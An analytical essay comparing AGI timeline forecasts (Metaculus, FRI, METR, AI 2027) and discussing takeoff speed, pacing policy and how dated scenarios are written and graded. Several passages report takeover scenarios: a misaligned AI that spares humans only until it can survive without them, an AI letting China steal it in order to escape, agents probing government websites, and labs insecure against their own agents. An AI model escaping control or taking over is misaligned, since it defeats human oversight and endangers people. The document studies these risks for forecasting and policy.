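Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* reproduces the Metaculus criteria for a "general AI system". The system has to pass a two-hour Turing test, in which judges can use text, images and audio and try hard to expose the machine, and assemble a complicated model car with robotic hands. A system could therefore automate nearly all office work and still fail on the robotics. It could also pass without being able to run a law firm.

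In August 2025, the median on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was July 2032, and the middle half of the probability ran from November 2027 to December 2041. The median moved to June 2033 that October and had moved back to October 2032 by July 2026. The AI 2027 forecasters' dates were hardly any earlier at the time. In April 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was about mid-2029 and Lifland's about mid-2033, with Metaculus between them. Most of the present gap opened when the AI 2027 forecasters moved their dates in November.

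In July 2025, the median forecast for the easier Metaculus milestone, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), was May 2027. A year later it was August 2028, although AI had improved quickly in the meantime. A likely reason is that the question requires one system to pass a set of older tests, including an Atari game, and AI companies have little reason to run those tests and announce the result. The later date may mostly mean that forecasters expect a longer wait for somebody to do so.

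### Do past mistakes discredit the panels?

The Forecasting Research Institute's forecasters have repeatedly underestimated how well AI would do on tests. In 2022 the institute held a four-month tournament in which 169 people made forecasts and tried to persuade one another (Hadshar). AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025).

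The 2026 panel made a similar mistake. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes. As the Forecasting Research Institute pointed out, that was already within the range of the median forecasts, with more than seven months of the year left. The experts' median date for an 80% horizon of eight hours was 2030, and the superforecasters' was 2028. If GPT-6 Astra's success rate falls with task length as earlier models' rates did, its 50% horizon of about a working week implies an 80% horizon of roughly 3 to 7 hours. At four months per doubling, the 80% horizon would pass eight hours by mid-2027, about three years before the experts' median.

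These misses don't show that the panel is equally wrong about AGI. Success on work that a computer can score may be weak evidence of the ability to manage a hospital, so someone who expected slow progress on both would have been wrong about the benchmarks but might still be right about the hospital. Naam's comparison of benchmark horizons with real research tasks gives this view some support.

But experts who are repeatedly surprised in the same direction should change their minds about more than the test that surprised them. FRI's panelists changed theirs only a little. Over nine months, those who answered both times raised their average rating of AI's importance by 2040 from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-point scale. The median date in AI Impacts' surveys for machines that can do every task moved more, from 2061 in 2016 to 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. Different people answered each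 time, so the shift doesn't show individuals changing their minds. Still, the last answers came before METR published its first time horizons, and it would be surprising if researchers gave 2042 today.

Forecasters with shorter timelines predicted benchmark results more accurately in at least one comparison. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that participants in its survey for 2025 were about right on benchmarks but underestimated AI companies' revenue. Their median date for AI better than people at every cognitive task was 2030. They deserve some credit for a year of good forecasts, but those forecasts covered the part of AI progress that is easiest to measure, and nobody can yet score their 2030 date.

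### Who chooses to answer

Those participants had also sought out a survey by the group behind *AI 2027*, so they were not a representative sample of informed opinion. People who expect transformative AI soon are more likely to work at AI companies, read about timelines and join forecasting sites, where they spend their time with others who made the same choice. Such a group can reach a strong consensus without much independent evidence. Employees with shares in an AI company also have a financial reason to believe that transformative AI is near.

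Staff at the leading AI companies may also know more than outside experts. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that by November, OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of AI agent effort for every workday of human labour. A professor with a small computing budget has probably not seen AI used on that scale. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at the leading companies. That split could come from better information inside the companies or from people who expect explosive growth choosing to work there, and the interviews can't separate the two.

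AI Impacts probably has too few company researchers in its sample, because the leading companies now publish less at the venues it draws on, and this would make its dates later. Only about 10% of the people it invited replied, which could make the dates earlier. One reader commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) argued that researchers who weren't worried about AI might not have opened the previous survey, which had a 15% response rate. AI Impacts found that most groups it could identify had replied at similar rates, but it couldn't check how interested the people who didn't reply were in the subject.

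Knowing how to build AI also doesn't make someone good at predicting when it will arrive. A specialist in medical imaging may never have tried to forecast anything outside her field, and a gap of 56 years between the answers to two nearly equivalent questions suggests that many respondents don't have a worked-out view. Superforecasters have practised forecasting, but on questions that resolve within months or a few years, and few of them work on AI. Yet they gave slightly earlier dates than FRI's experts, so unfamiliarity with the technology can't be the whole reason for late forecasts.

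The median is not a consensus either. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributed about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts to disagreement between experts and the rest to each expert's own uncertainty. Some panelists' forecasts must be much closer to those in *AI 2027* than the median of 2050 suggests.

### What is left after matching the questions

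A rough calculation shows how much of the gap comes from definitions and how much from timing. Suppose FRI's AGI arrives either two or ten years after TED-AI, because of price, public access, hard-to-automate occupations and the wait for agreement. Subtracting that delay turns the experts' unconditional forecast into one for TED-AI. Suppose also that METR's November findings were three times as likely if TED-AI was coming by the date the experts had given a 20% chance as they were if it was not. That evidence would raise the 20% to 43%.

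| Delay between TED-AI and FRI's AGI | Median for TED-AI before METR's study | Median after it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | About 2055 | About 2042 |
| 10 years | About 2047 | About 2034 |

The factor of three is invented, and ten years seems too long given how quickly the price of AI falls. On these numbers, the new evidence matters more than the definition. AI 2027 also assumes no deliberate slowdown, but FRI's panelists did not. If there is a 25% chance of a slowdown, and a slowdown would cut the chance of TED-AI before 2028 to 10%, the range of 35% to 65% falls to about 29% to 51%, which is still far above anything the panel's answers support.

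A real disagreement of perhaps five to fifteen years therefore remains, probably more about what follows SAR than about SAR itself. None of the questions in the table concerns AI research alone. Someone who expects SAR in 2027 and TED-AI in the 2040s must believe that the best research staff in the world, working at machine speed, would need well over a decade to produce AI that could do other desk jobs. That is possible if the remaining skills depend on experience that is slow to gain in the outside world, but few panelists probably had such a long gap in mind. Most of those with late dates probably also expect SAR well after 2027, and METR's study is more direct evidence about when SAR will arrive than their answers about AGI.

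## How does the arrival date change the course of a takeoff?

The course of a takeoff depends partly on the year in which AI takes over AI research. A company that reached that point in 2032 would have more chips than one that reached it in 2027, and its rivals, the available robots and the laws would probably be different too. So a scenario set in 2032 can't just be *AI 2027* with five years added to every date. Some of the differences would speed up takeoff and others would slow it down. Whether a delay makes takeoff safer depends mostly on what people do with the extra time.

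### An early date suggests a fast takeoff

The arrival date is also evidence about how hard the remaining steps are. In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, from AXRP, Lifland explained why he expects early arrivals and fast takeoffs to go together. Forecasters don't know how much computing power and algorithmic progress each milestone requires. If AI takes over coding within a year, that milestone evidently didn't require much more of either, so the later ones probably won't.

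Some invented numbers illustrate the effect. Suppose that effective compute grows 13-fold a year and that progress becomes five times as fast once AI does the research. Suppose also that going from the Automated Coder to superintelligence takes the same increase in effective compute as going from today's AI to the Automated Coder. If that increase is 100-fold, the Automated Coder arrives in 1.8 years and takeoff lasts about four months. If it is a million-fold, the Automated Coder arrives in 5.4 years and takeoff lasts 13 months.

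This reasoning applies only when the delay has a technical cause. If a war or a treaty held AI back until 2032, the late date would not be evidence that the remaining steps were hard, and takeoff could be very fast once development resumed.

### Five more years of chips

The clearest reason to expect a faster takeoff after a delay is that companies keep buying chips. If the computing power of the largest AI chip clusters kept growing 2.5-fold each year, for example, five more years would multiply it by about 98. OpenBrain could then run almost 20 million copies of its superhuman coder instead of 200,000.

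But if the milestone comes later because it takes a larger AI, each copy will probably need more compute to run. The table shows how large this effect is, and what happens if the clusters grow more slowly.

| Growth of the largest clusters | Computing power after five years | Copies at the same cost each | Copies at ten times the cost each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times a year | 98 times | 19.5 million | 2 million |
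| 2.5 times a year for two years, then 1.5 times | 21 times | 4.2 million | 420,000 |
| 1.5 times a year | 7.6 times | 1.5 million | 150,000 |

The company would also have more computing power for experiments, but five more years of research would have used up many of the easier ideas. The AI Futures Model's research formula gives a rough idea of the balance. If software efficiency grew fivefold a year, it would be about 3,100 times higher after five years. A given amount of research effort would then produce about a thirteenth as much growth, using Lifland's central value for how quickly ideas get harder to find.

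If research effort rises in proportion to computing power, having 98 times the chips more than makes up for this, and the later takeoff starts almost eight times as fast. If effort rises only with the square root of computing power, the later takeoff starts about a fifth slower. The square root may be more accurate if researchers mostly need experiments close in size to the best AI, because those experiments grow along with the clusters. With only 21 times the chips, the later takeoff starts 1.7 times as fast if effort rises in proportion to computing power, and about a third as fast if it rises with the square root.

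Growth in the number of chips also matters once takeoff has begun. Lifland told AXRP that he expected this growth to slow a lot in the 2030s, and his earlier estimates implied that AI research couldn't keep accelerating without more chips. A takeoff in the 2030s might therefore start with more chips but slow down sooner, unless AI also learned to design and build chips faster.

### How the authors estimate takeoff length

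The takeoff forecast that accompanied *AI 2027* left out growth in chips. Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated how long a company's human researchers would need to get from one milestone to the next without help from AI, then divided that time by the speed-up that AI at the first milestone would provide. In an example that Lifland only partly remembered, people would need three years to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman researcher, but the coder makes research five times as fast, so the step takes about seven months.

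They estimated the speed-ups using rough calculations and surveys. The survey questions included how much slower research would go with a tenth of the computing power for experiments. Lifland thought the estimates of human time were the weakest part, and he found it hard even to know how to ask about them.

In early 2026 his median for the time from the Automated Coder to superintelligence was two years, with roughly a 20% chance of ten years or more. His median dates for the Automated Coder and TED-AI were about three years apart, but his median for the gap between them was about 1.25 years. This can happen when both dates have long tails. For example, there might be five equally likely futures in which the Automated Coder arrives in 2028, 2030, 2032, 2036 and 2045, and TED-AI follows one, five, one, one and ten years later. The median dates are then 2032 and 2035, but the median gap is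 one year. A writer who sets the length of a story's takeoff by subtracting one median date from the other will usually make it too long.

In August 2026 Lifland again shortened the newer model's takeoffs by hand, because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip-making and the wider economy. Halstead adjusted for the same omission more explicitly. For each simulated takeoff from the Automated Coder to TED-AI, he randomly chose a cap of two years, five years, ten years or no cap, with equal probability. He also gave each simulation a 25% chance of a six-month minimum, because the model ignores many steps in real research, some of which may have to happen one after another.

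Halstead thought automated hardware research would make takeoffs of five years or more quite unlikely. His caps are milder than this view suggests, since half of the 20-year takeoffs would still last at least ten years. The caps also don't depend on the arrival date, although they probably should. A two-year limit is more plausible for a 2035 arrival than for a 2027 one, because by 2035 robots may already be doing much of the work in chip factories.

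### What a small panel expected after an early arrival

Other forecasters have considered what would happen if AI matched top human researchers as early as 2027. In August 2025, METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* reported on its pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute. Eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters estimated the probability that AI progress would become three times as fast. This was defined as effective compute growing as much in a two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024.

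The median expert gave this acceleration a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. METR then asked them to suppose that AI did better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, but the experts' rose only to 20.5%. When both groups imagined a panel of experts agreeing that AI could replace human researchers, the experts thought the acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained very sceptical.

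The deadline probably lowered these answers. The last two-year period that counted was 2027 and 2028. If AI matched top researchers only at the end of 2027, after a year of ordinary progress, five years' worth of progress would have to happen in 2028. Someone could therefore have expected progress to become three times as fast once AI matched top researchers and still have answered with a low probability.

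The two groups disagreed much more about the effects on society. For each of four extreme events, including a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 and a doubling of the world's energy use within a year, the experts' median was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. A gap remained even when they assumed a tenfold acceleration. Superforecasters pointed to physical barriers and human intervention, while experts tended to assume that such an acceleration meant AGI had arrived. The survey is only weak evidence about takeoff because it had 18 participants, some of whose answers differed by several orders of magnitude. It does suggest that people who agree on how fast research will go can still disagree about its effects on the physical world.

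### Robots and factories

Those physical barriers may shrink with time. In *AI 2027*, the intelligence explosion comes first, and AI then spends 2028 and 2029 building robots that build more robots. Lifland told AXRP that the misaligned AI in the race ending doesn't rush to kill people, because it wants to be almost certain it can survive without them.

If robots already ran many mines, power plants and chip factories when takeoff began, AI could skip much of the work of building an automated industry. The economy would change faster, and a misaligned AI would have less reason to wait. In this respect, a delay makes takeoff faster and more dangerous. But a slow build-up of robots before takeoff would at least give governments some practice in regulating them, which OpenBrain's government never gets.

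### The value of a lead

A lead of a few months matters more in a fast takeoff. If research runs at ten times its ordinary pace, a company two months ahead is ahead by 20 months of ordinary progress, compared with four months if research runs at twice the ordinary pace. A slower takeoff therefore gives rivals a better chance to catch up before the leader's advantage becomes decisive.

It is less clear whether the lead itself grows or shrinks during a delay. AI 2027 gave OpenBrain a clear lead because OpenAI seemed to be ahead when the writing began in early 2024. Lifland now thinks a close race is more likely, and that he and his coauthors could have foreseen it if they had guessed that computing power would be spread among several companies. He expects a close race to shorten the time companies keep their best AI to themselves and to make it harder for one of them to seize power. It could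 also make companies less willing to stop for safety problems.

Lifland also described a scenario by Steven Veld, a researcher the group mentored, in which several companies are in the race. In this scenario, a misaligned AI lets China "steal" it in order to escape.

A later arrival could also widen or narrow the gap between the United States and China. In August 2026 the AI 2027 team put Chinese AI about four months behind on Epoch AI's index, though they suspected the true gap was larger. They still thought China had about 12% of the world's computing power. A delay would give China time to build more chip factories, but it would also give American companies time to buy more chips.

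A slow takeoff wouldn't necessarily keep the United States and China level. *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander's essay introducing the group's second scenario, gives an example in which AI makes the American economy grow 150% a year and the Chinese one 100%. After ten years, the American economy has grown nine times as much as the Chinese one, enough to threaten China without any sudden breakthrough.

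### Security

Better security is one of the more straightforward benefits a delay could bring. In *AI 2027*, China steals OpenBrain's model weights, which leaves the company with too small a lead for a long pause. The scenario has OpenBrain able to resist criminal hackers and disgruntled employees by mid-2026. When the authors checked that prediction in August, they judged that Anthropic and OpenAI hadn't reached that standard, mainly because neither company was secure against its own AI agents. They thought the companies might be doing better at protecting their weights.

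Five more years might be enough to fix this if the companies tried. But preventing theft doesn't stop others from training a similar AI themselves. Suppose the cost of training an AI of a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. An AI that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $4 million in five years and $17,000 in ten. Alexander worries that a dangerous AI might eventually need only a university laboratory's hardware, and then no government could be sure that nobody was training one.

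### AI 2040, a later date by choice

The AI 2027 team's next scenario, published in July 2026, was about what governments could do with a delay. In it, the United States and China agree to hold back superintelligence, which would otherwise have arrived in 2030. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* announcement described Plan A, the course it recommends, as "the least bad plan we currently know of". The table compares the new scenario with *AI 2027*.

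| | *AI 2027* | *AI 2040: Plan A* |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Forecast | Recommendation, with a forecast of its effects |
| AI takes over AI research | 2027 | 2030 if governments don't act |
| Superintelligence | Late 2027 if the company races, April 2028 if it slows down | 2040 or later |
| Takeoff length | About a year | About six years from the Automated Coder to AI able to take over |
| Main actors | One American company and the US and Chinese governments | The US and Chinese governments, then most other countries and dozens of companies |
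| Ending | Human extinction in 2030, or a small group in charge | People hand some government powers to AI they trust, then develop superintelligence carefully |

*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) summarises the story, in which Congress passes an AI transparency law in 2027 that changes little, and AI becomes the biggest election issue in 2028. Under the 2029 deal, companies declare their chips, each country sends inspectors to the other's data centres, and all new training stops for a year. From 2030, companies train stronger AI again, but they must do nearly all their research in the open. They pause in 2035, once AI matches top human experts in every field, and spend the next five years working out how to make more powerful AI trustworthy.

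Each country also builds its new data centres where the other could easily attack them, with China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia. A country that broke the deal would risk losing its own chips.

The default date of 2030 was roughly the median forecast of Thomas Larsen, who led the project, when the team began. If his colleagues' November forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 is right, AI will be doing the research about two years before the deal in Plan A. The pause stops new training but lets companies keep running the AI they already have, which would be much riskier if that AI could already replace their researchers.

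An earlier date would also leave governments less time to prepare. Alexander estimates that the technology to check what a data centre is doing would take one to two years to get ready. Governments could start sooner with declarations and inspectors, but only if they accepted the need for a deal. A commenter on the AI Futures Project announcement doubted that politicians would connect AI safety with China policy by 2028, and thought a sufficiently alarmed government might simply take over the AI companies.

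*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), co-written by the philosopher Will MacAskill, argues that if AI compressed a century of technological progress into a few years, governments would have to make many hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession, about matters such as new weapons and AI-enabled dictatorship. A later takeoff would give them more time to prepare for these decisions, but only a slower one would give them more time between decisions.

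### Later scenarios by other authors

Other groups vary the speed of progress without tying it to a single date. *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, from the Centre for Future Generations, contains five main scenarios, each with two endings. The scenarios differ in whether automated research leads quickly to general-purpose AI agents and whether one actor dominates development or several compete. In the gradual scenarios, progress levels off and companies build narrower systems for particular uses, so no takeoff follows. This approach is useful because it covers a fast takeoff with several competitors, a real possibility that neither *AI 2027* nor Plan A describes.

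*AI Scenarios 2030*, from the British government's science office (GO-Science), uses a fixed year instead. It combines six major uncertainties into five contrasting futures for 2030, meant to help policymakers plan. It replaces a 2023 set because AI, investment and geopolitics had changed so much since then. Plan A is a more useful guide to what an international deal would involve, but the British set would be more helpful to a department that wanted to test its policies against several futures.

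### How much safety does a delay buy?

Lifland has estimated what would happen if the United States tried each of several plans, starting in early 2029. Hamamoto reports Lifland's estimates, along with the range of probabilities that five of the authors gave for each plan happening.

| Plan | Time from Automated Coder to AI able to take over | Chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI | Chance that it happens |
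|---|---|---|---|
| Verified slowdown with China (Plan A) | 6 years | 72% | 3–15% |
| Sabotage China's AI and use the lead for safety | 2–3 years | 50% | 8–15% |
| Slow down through domestic regulation | 1.5 years | 45% | 8–25% |
| Leading company uses some of its lead for safety | 1.1 years | 40% | 10–20% |
| Race | 1 year | 25% | 25–50% |

Lifland said he was "very much not confident" in the exact numbers, but they show that he doesn't expect a later start to slow takeoff by itself. A race that begins in 2029 still takes about a year, as in *AI 2027*. The numbers also suggest that how people use the time matters as much as how much of it they have. When the leading company uses some of its lead to work on safety, takeoff is only about five weeks longer than in a race, but the chance of avoiding a takeover is 15 percentage points higher.

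Short delays may not be enough, though. The *AI 2027* team tried to write a good ending that didn't rely on solving alignment in two or three months, but found none that seemed politically realistic. A delay before takeoff gives safety researchers more years, but they have to spend them studying weaker AI, which may not behave like the AI they are worried about. Plan A therefore pauses at top-expert level, when AI is capable enough to help with alignment research but people can still keep it inside a guarded data centre.

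Alexander also sees dangers in waiting too long. The nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years, and an AI deal could collapse too. He assumes that each country could hide about 1.5% of its chips, and cites an estimate that a secret project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion with those chips. He therefore thinks the extra time from a deal should be used within a decade or two.

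Plan A also lets the world's stock of chips keep growing while it holds back progress in algorithms. By 2034 the world has the equivalent of 60 billion H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip. One reader in an online forum discussion of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* objected that a breakthrough in algorithms would be far more dangerous in a world with that many chips. The example of five more years of chips has the same problem, except that here governments would have created it on purpose.

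Plan A takes this approach because governments can switch off a data centre but can't take back an algorithm once it leaks. Another commenter preferred the opposite: restrict chips tightly and let research on algorithms continue more slowly. He thought this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. Limits on chips seem easier to check, since inspectors can count chips. But restricting them would give up much of the economic growth that Plan A relies on to make a slowdown attractive to governments and their voters.

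## How should scenarios and plans be built when the date is uncertain?

Anyone who writes a dated story about AI has to give each event a month, however unsure they are of the year. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time and then redid it, without aiming for any particular ending. They wrote the race ending first and later added the slowdown ending, which branches from roughly the same premises, because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome.

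Lifland told AXRP that with only one ending, readers might have overestimated the team's confidence in it. He also said that the timelines forecast influenced the story less than people might assume. The team made its forecast of computing power early and put it straight into the story. It made the timelines and takeoff forecasts later, and used them partly to space out the milestones but mostly to explain dates it had already chosen.

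### What detail costs and what it gains

Adding a claim to a scenario usually makes the whole scenario less likely to come true, and never makes it more likely. If a scenario contains ten independent claims and each is 80% likely, the chance that all ten are right is about 11%. With twenty claims it is about 1%. These chances are higher if the claims tend to be true or false together, as they often do in real scenarios.

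The authors accepted this drawback. For example, they had to decide what their fictional AI wanted, and they chose an AI that comes to treat things useful for almost any goal as ends in themselves. Lifland recalled giving that outcome a chance of perhaps 10% or 20%.

In return, readers can check the story, because a revenue figure with a date is easier to test than a claim that AI will matter a lot in the late 2020s. Kokotajlo had tried the method before, in an August 2021 story about the years up to 2026. He predicted that AI would reason in writing before answering, that the United States would restrict chip exports and that training runs would cost $100 million. According to Astral Codex Ten, he also made mistakes. The export controls came in late 2022 instead of mid-2024, AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2022 instead of 2025, and a predicted rise in AI propaganda did not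 happen. This is only one story, but two of these three errors were about timing, which suggests that the method may be better at predicting what will happen than when.

Writing one likely step after another also produces too few surprises. Lifland gave the example of a 3% chance each month that something extraordinary happens. A writer who always picks the most likely outcome for each month would never include such an event, yet the chance of at least one over the 33 months from April 2025 to the end of 2027 is about 63%. Lifland thought the team should probably have included more such events, though critics could then have attacked each one as far-fetched. A writer could choose them at random, using the estimated odds, and tell readers so.

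### Which year should the story use?

In an online discussion, one reader called it slightly disingenuous to set AI 2027 in the most likely year even though Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. The reader would have picked 2029 or 2030. Even 2030 sounds very soon to most people, and if 2027 passes quietly, many will decide that the authors are always wrong and miss the warning.

An AI 2027 co-author replied that a scenario can use any year between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles of a forecast, as long as its writers are open about the choice. He said the story was meant to represent Kokotajlo's view because giving one person the final say works better than writing by committee. He granted that a date between the team members' medians would also have been reasonable.

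Lifland's December 2025 forecast for the Automated Coder had its 10th percentile in 2027 and its 90th in 2085, so this rule would have let him set a story in nearly any year from the late 2020s to past the middle of the century. The rule also allows 2027, but barely, since Scott Alexander's description of the 2027 story as an "80th percentile fast scenario" puts it at about the 20th percentile.

Choosing the median year isn't automatically more honest, either. The invented forecaster gave 2027 a 20% chance and 2029, the median year, a 10% chance. A story set in 2029 would be half as likely to have the right year as one set in 2027, but on average it would miss by fewer years. A writer testing emergency plans has good reason to choose an early year, while one telling a ministry when to expect AGI should give the median and the range around it.

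Another commenter defended the early date with an analogy. The steps someone lists for a project might add up to four months, yet they might expect to finish in six because unforeseen delays are likely. The four-month list is still more useful to a colleague who wants to criticise the plan. This is a good defence of the story but doesn't justify its title as well, because people read a year in a title as a forecast that allows for delays.

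Toby Ord wrote in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that most people treat a named year as the point when they can start complaining that the event hasn't happened. In March 2026, he expected some of these complaints in 2027. He used Kokotajlo's own forecast at the time to show how little one year can convey. The forecast's most likely year for AI that matches top experts was 2028, but it gave only a 27% chance of such AI existing by then. Its median was 2030, with a 10% chance that it would take more than 25 years.

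Disclosure in a foreword can't fix this, since many people see only the title. Alexander's launch post came closer with its subtitle, "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". A title that names a year could likewise include that year's probability. If a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) does arrive in 2027, the title will look insightful, but on Alexander's odds that would be partly luck.

### Grading the story against events

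A dated story can also be a forecasting tool. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) describes writing a detailed story, waiting, and then checking whether events are roughly following it. If they are, forecasters estimate how fast events are moving compared with the story and shift its remaining dates to match. A pace of 100% means events are on schedule, and 50% means they take twice as long. The table shows some of the results from February and August 2026.

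| Prediction in *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|
| AI scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, by mid-2025 | 74.5%, up from 72% |
| The leading company reaches $18 billion in annualized revenue in 2025 | About $20 billion |
| The leading company is worth $500 billion in June 2025 | October 2025 |
| The leader's American rivals are 3 to 9 months behind | 0 to 2 months behind |
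| China merges its AI projects in mid-2026 | No sign of it |

The valuation took about six months after publication to reach $500 billion, compared with about two in the story, so it grew at roughly a third of the predicted pace. Many of the story's descriptions of 2025 were more accurate than its numbers. For example, AI agents could book a trip but few people used them regularly, while coding agents quickly became popular.

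The graders got February's overall pace of about 65% by first averaging the predictions within each category. When they averaged the 15 predictions individually, the mean was 75% and the median 84%. They preferred the lower figure because seven of the 15 concerned computing power, which they considered less central. That's a sensible reason, but how the predictions are combined can change the grade by almost 20 points.

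The grade also depends on what counts as the prediction. Coding time horizons were growing at 104% of the pace predicted by a central run of the 2025 model, but at only 66% of the pace shown in the faulty graph that the team had shared. The graders gave AI's help with software research a very low mark, mostly because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was already helping in early 2025. One of them wrote in a reply at Second Thoughts that the 17% in their table referred to the pace of progress and didn't mean that AI gave only 17% of the predicted help.

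By August, AI Futures Project had raised its estimate of the overall pace to between 70% and 90%. Its largest error was in predicting how much the public would care about AI, although the graders suspected they had picked a poor survey to measure this. Part of the rise may come from a change in the test, because the graders had dropped old predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. Those scores included the SWE-bench miss, one of the worst in February.

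### Turning a pace into a date

The graders' August footnote converts a pace of 75% into a date for the Automated Coder:

(2027 − 2025.25) × (1 / 0.75) + 2025.25 = 2027.58

The story came out in early April 2025, or 2025.25, and the formula puts the Automated Coder at the very start of 2027. The story therefore takes 1.75 years to get there. At 75% of the pace, reality takes 2.33 years and arrives around the beginning of August 2027. Other paces give these dates:

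| Pace | Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| 60% | March 2028 |
| 65% | December 2027 |
| 75% | August 2027 |
| 90% | March 2027 |

If the formula used March 2027, when the story's superhuman coder appears, each date would be two to three months later.

These dates are rough because the pace may change from the 75% measured so far. By August 2026, 16 months at that pace had covered 12 months of the scenario, leaving nine before the Automated Coder arrives. If the pace stays at 75%, those nine months take a year, until August 2027. If it doubles to 150%, they take six months, until February 2027. If it falls to 50%, they take 18 months, until February 2028.

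Lifland and colleagues have revised their dates in both directions. In February, they calculated that if progress stayed at 65% of the scenario's pace, takeoff would come between late 2027 and mid-2029. They expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so they moved the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. In November, they moved their dates earlier because METR had found that progress was accelerating. Rescaling a scenario's dates is a useful check while progress is steady, but it is least reliable near a takeoff, when the date matters most.

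### Forecasting as if nobody slows down

Before August 2026, it was unclear whether AI Futures Project's dates allowed for government intervention. The group admitted that its supplementary materials had implied that they did, but its forecasters had hardly thought about the question and some had assumed that the dates did not. They now forecast what would happen if AI development went as fast as is technically feasible, which they consider more informative than guessing how likely various slowdowns are.

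A forecast that assumes no deliberate slowdown seems right for anyone deciding whether to slow AI down. An official needs to know what will happen if she does nothing. If the forecast already counted on her acting, it would give a later date and make action look less urgent. But if a slowdown does happen, the forecast becomes almost impossible to grade.

The condition is also somewhat vague. In November the forecasters assumed "no substantial deliberate slowdown", which is looser than the August wording. Companies did slow themselves down in 2026. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, and the Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after agents probed government websites. OpenAI had still released a new frontier model, GPT-6.2 Astra, by early December, according to thezvi.

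Such pauses probably moved the date of SAR by weeks at most. If the first company to build a SAR sets the date and its rivals keep their pace, a pause by the leader can't delay that date by more than its lead over them. The February graders put that lead at two months or less.

A coordinated slowdown could do much more. In July, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on tools for "pacing the frontier". *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) interprets pacing as controlling when AI above a stated level of ability is developed. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes a first step in which companies regularly report how they use their computing power and outside auditors check the reports.

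In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose capping the share of compute that companies spend on making AI more capable. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. In their example, a company starts at 64%. If research speed varies with the square root of that share, the cap cuts speed by about half, and 12 months of work takes 25, which fits their estimate. If speed were proportional to the share, the delay would exceed three years, so the estimate is very sensitive to how much compute affects research speed. Larsen and Dean think a year would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover and should be used to set up something more durable.

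Restrictions differ in how much they change the date. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI* distinguishes limits on computing power or automated research, which slow the growth of AI's abilities, from rules that make companies test finished models for longer before release. Longer testing would delay public releases but might hardly affect when a company has SAR, since the company can use it internally before release.

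It's hard to say how likely a real slowdown is. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) expects governments to try pacing before long, although nobody has agreed on what it would involve. In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, two Berkeley professors describe a plan to halt training for perhaps ten years by making only chips that can run existing AI. According to the article, the American and Chinese governments have so far refused to slow AI through regulation.

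The November elections somewhat improved the odds of Congress passing a pacing bill. According to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Democrats will hold at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. But President Trump opposes pacing, and overriding his veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Even if every Democrat voted for the bill, at least 11 Republican senators would have to join them.

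### One story, branches or several dates?

The two endings of *AI 2027* diverge only in the autumn of 2027, after AI systems have taken over AI research. They show what might follow from one decision, but both assume the same early date, so they offer little to a reader preparing for 2035.

Several shorter stories set at different dates would cover that uncertainty better. Ord divided Kokotajlo's early 2026 forecast by American presidential term: 28% for the current one, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for later. A team could write one story for each period and print its probability on the first page. Each story would have less detail, since *AI 2027* took more than a year to produce. Readers might also pick whichever story suited them, so each story would always have to appear with its probability.

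Signposts are events that would make one scenario more likely than another, and they help readers update those probabilities. In February, AI Futures Project listed what to expect by the end of 2026 if events kept pace with *AI 2027*. The table compares three of those expectations with later evidence.

| Signpost for the end of 2026 | Later evidence |
|---|---|
| AI makes software research 1.9 times as fast | About 1.5 to 2.6 times at Anthropic, if half of ordinary progress comes from software |
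| The leading company reaches $55 billion in annualized revenue | At least $52.5 billion by August, since OpenAI and Anthropic together had $105 billion |
| AI completes coding tasks of about three working weeks 80% of the time | Roughly 3 to 7 hours for GPT-6 Astra, judging by earlier models' success rates |

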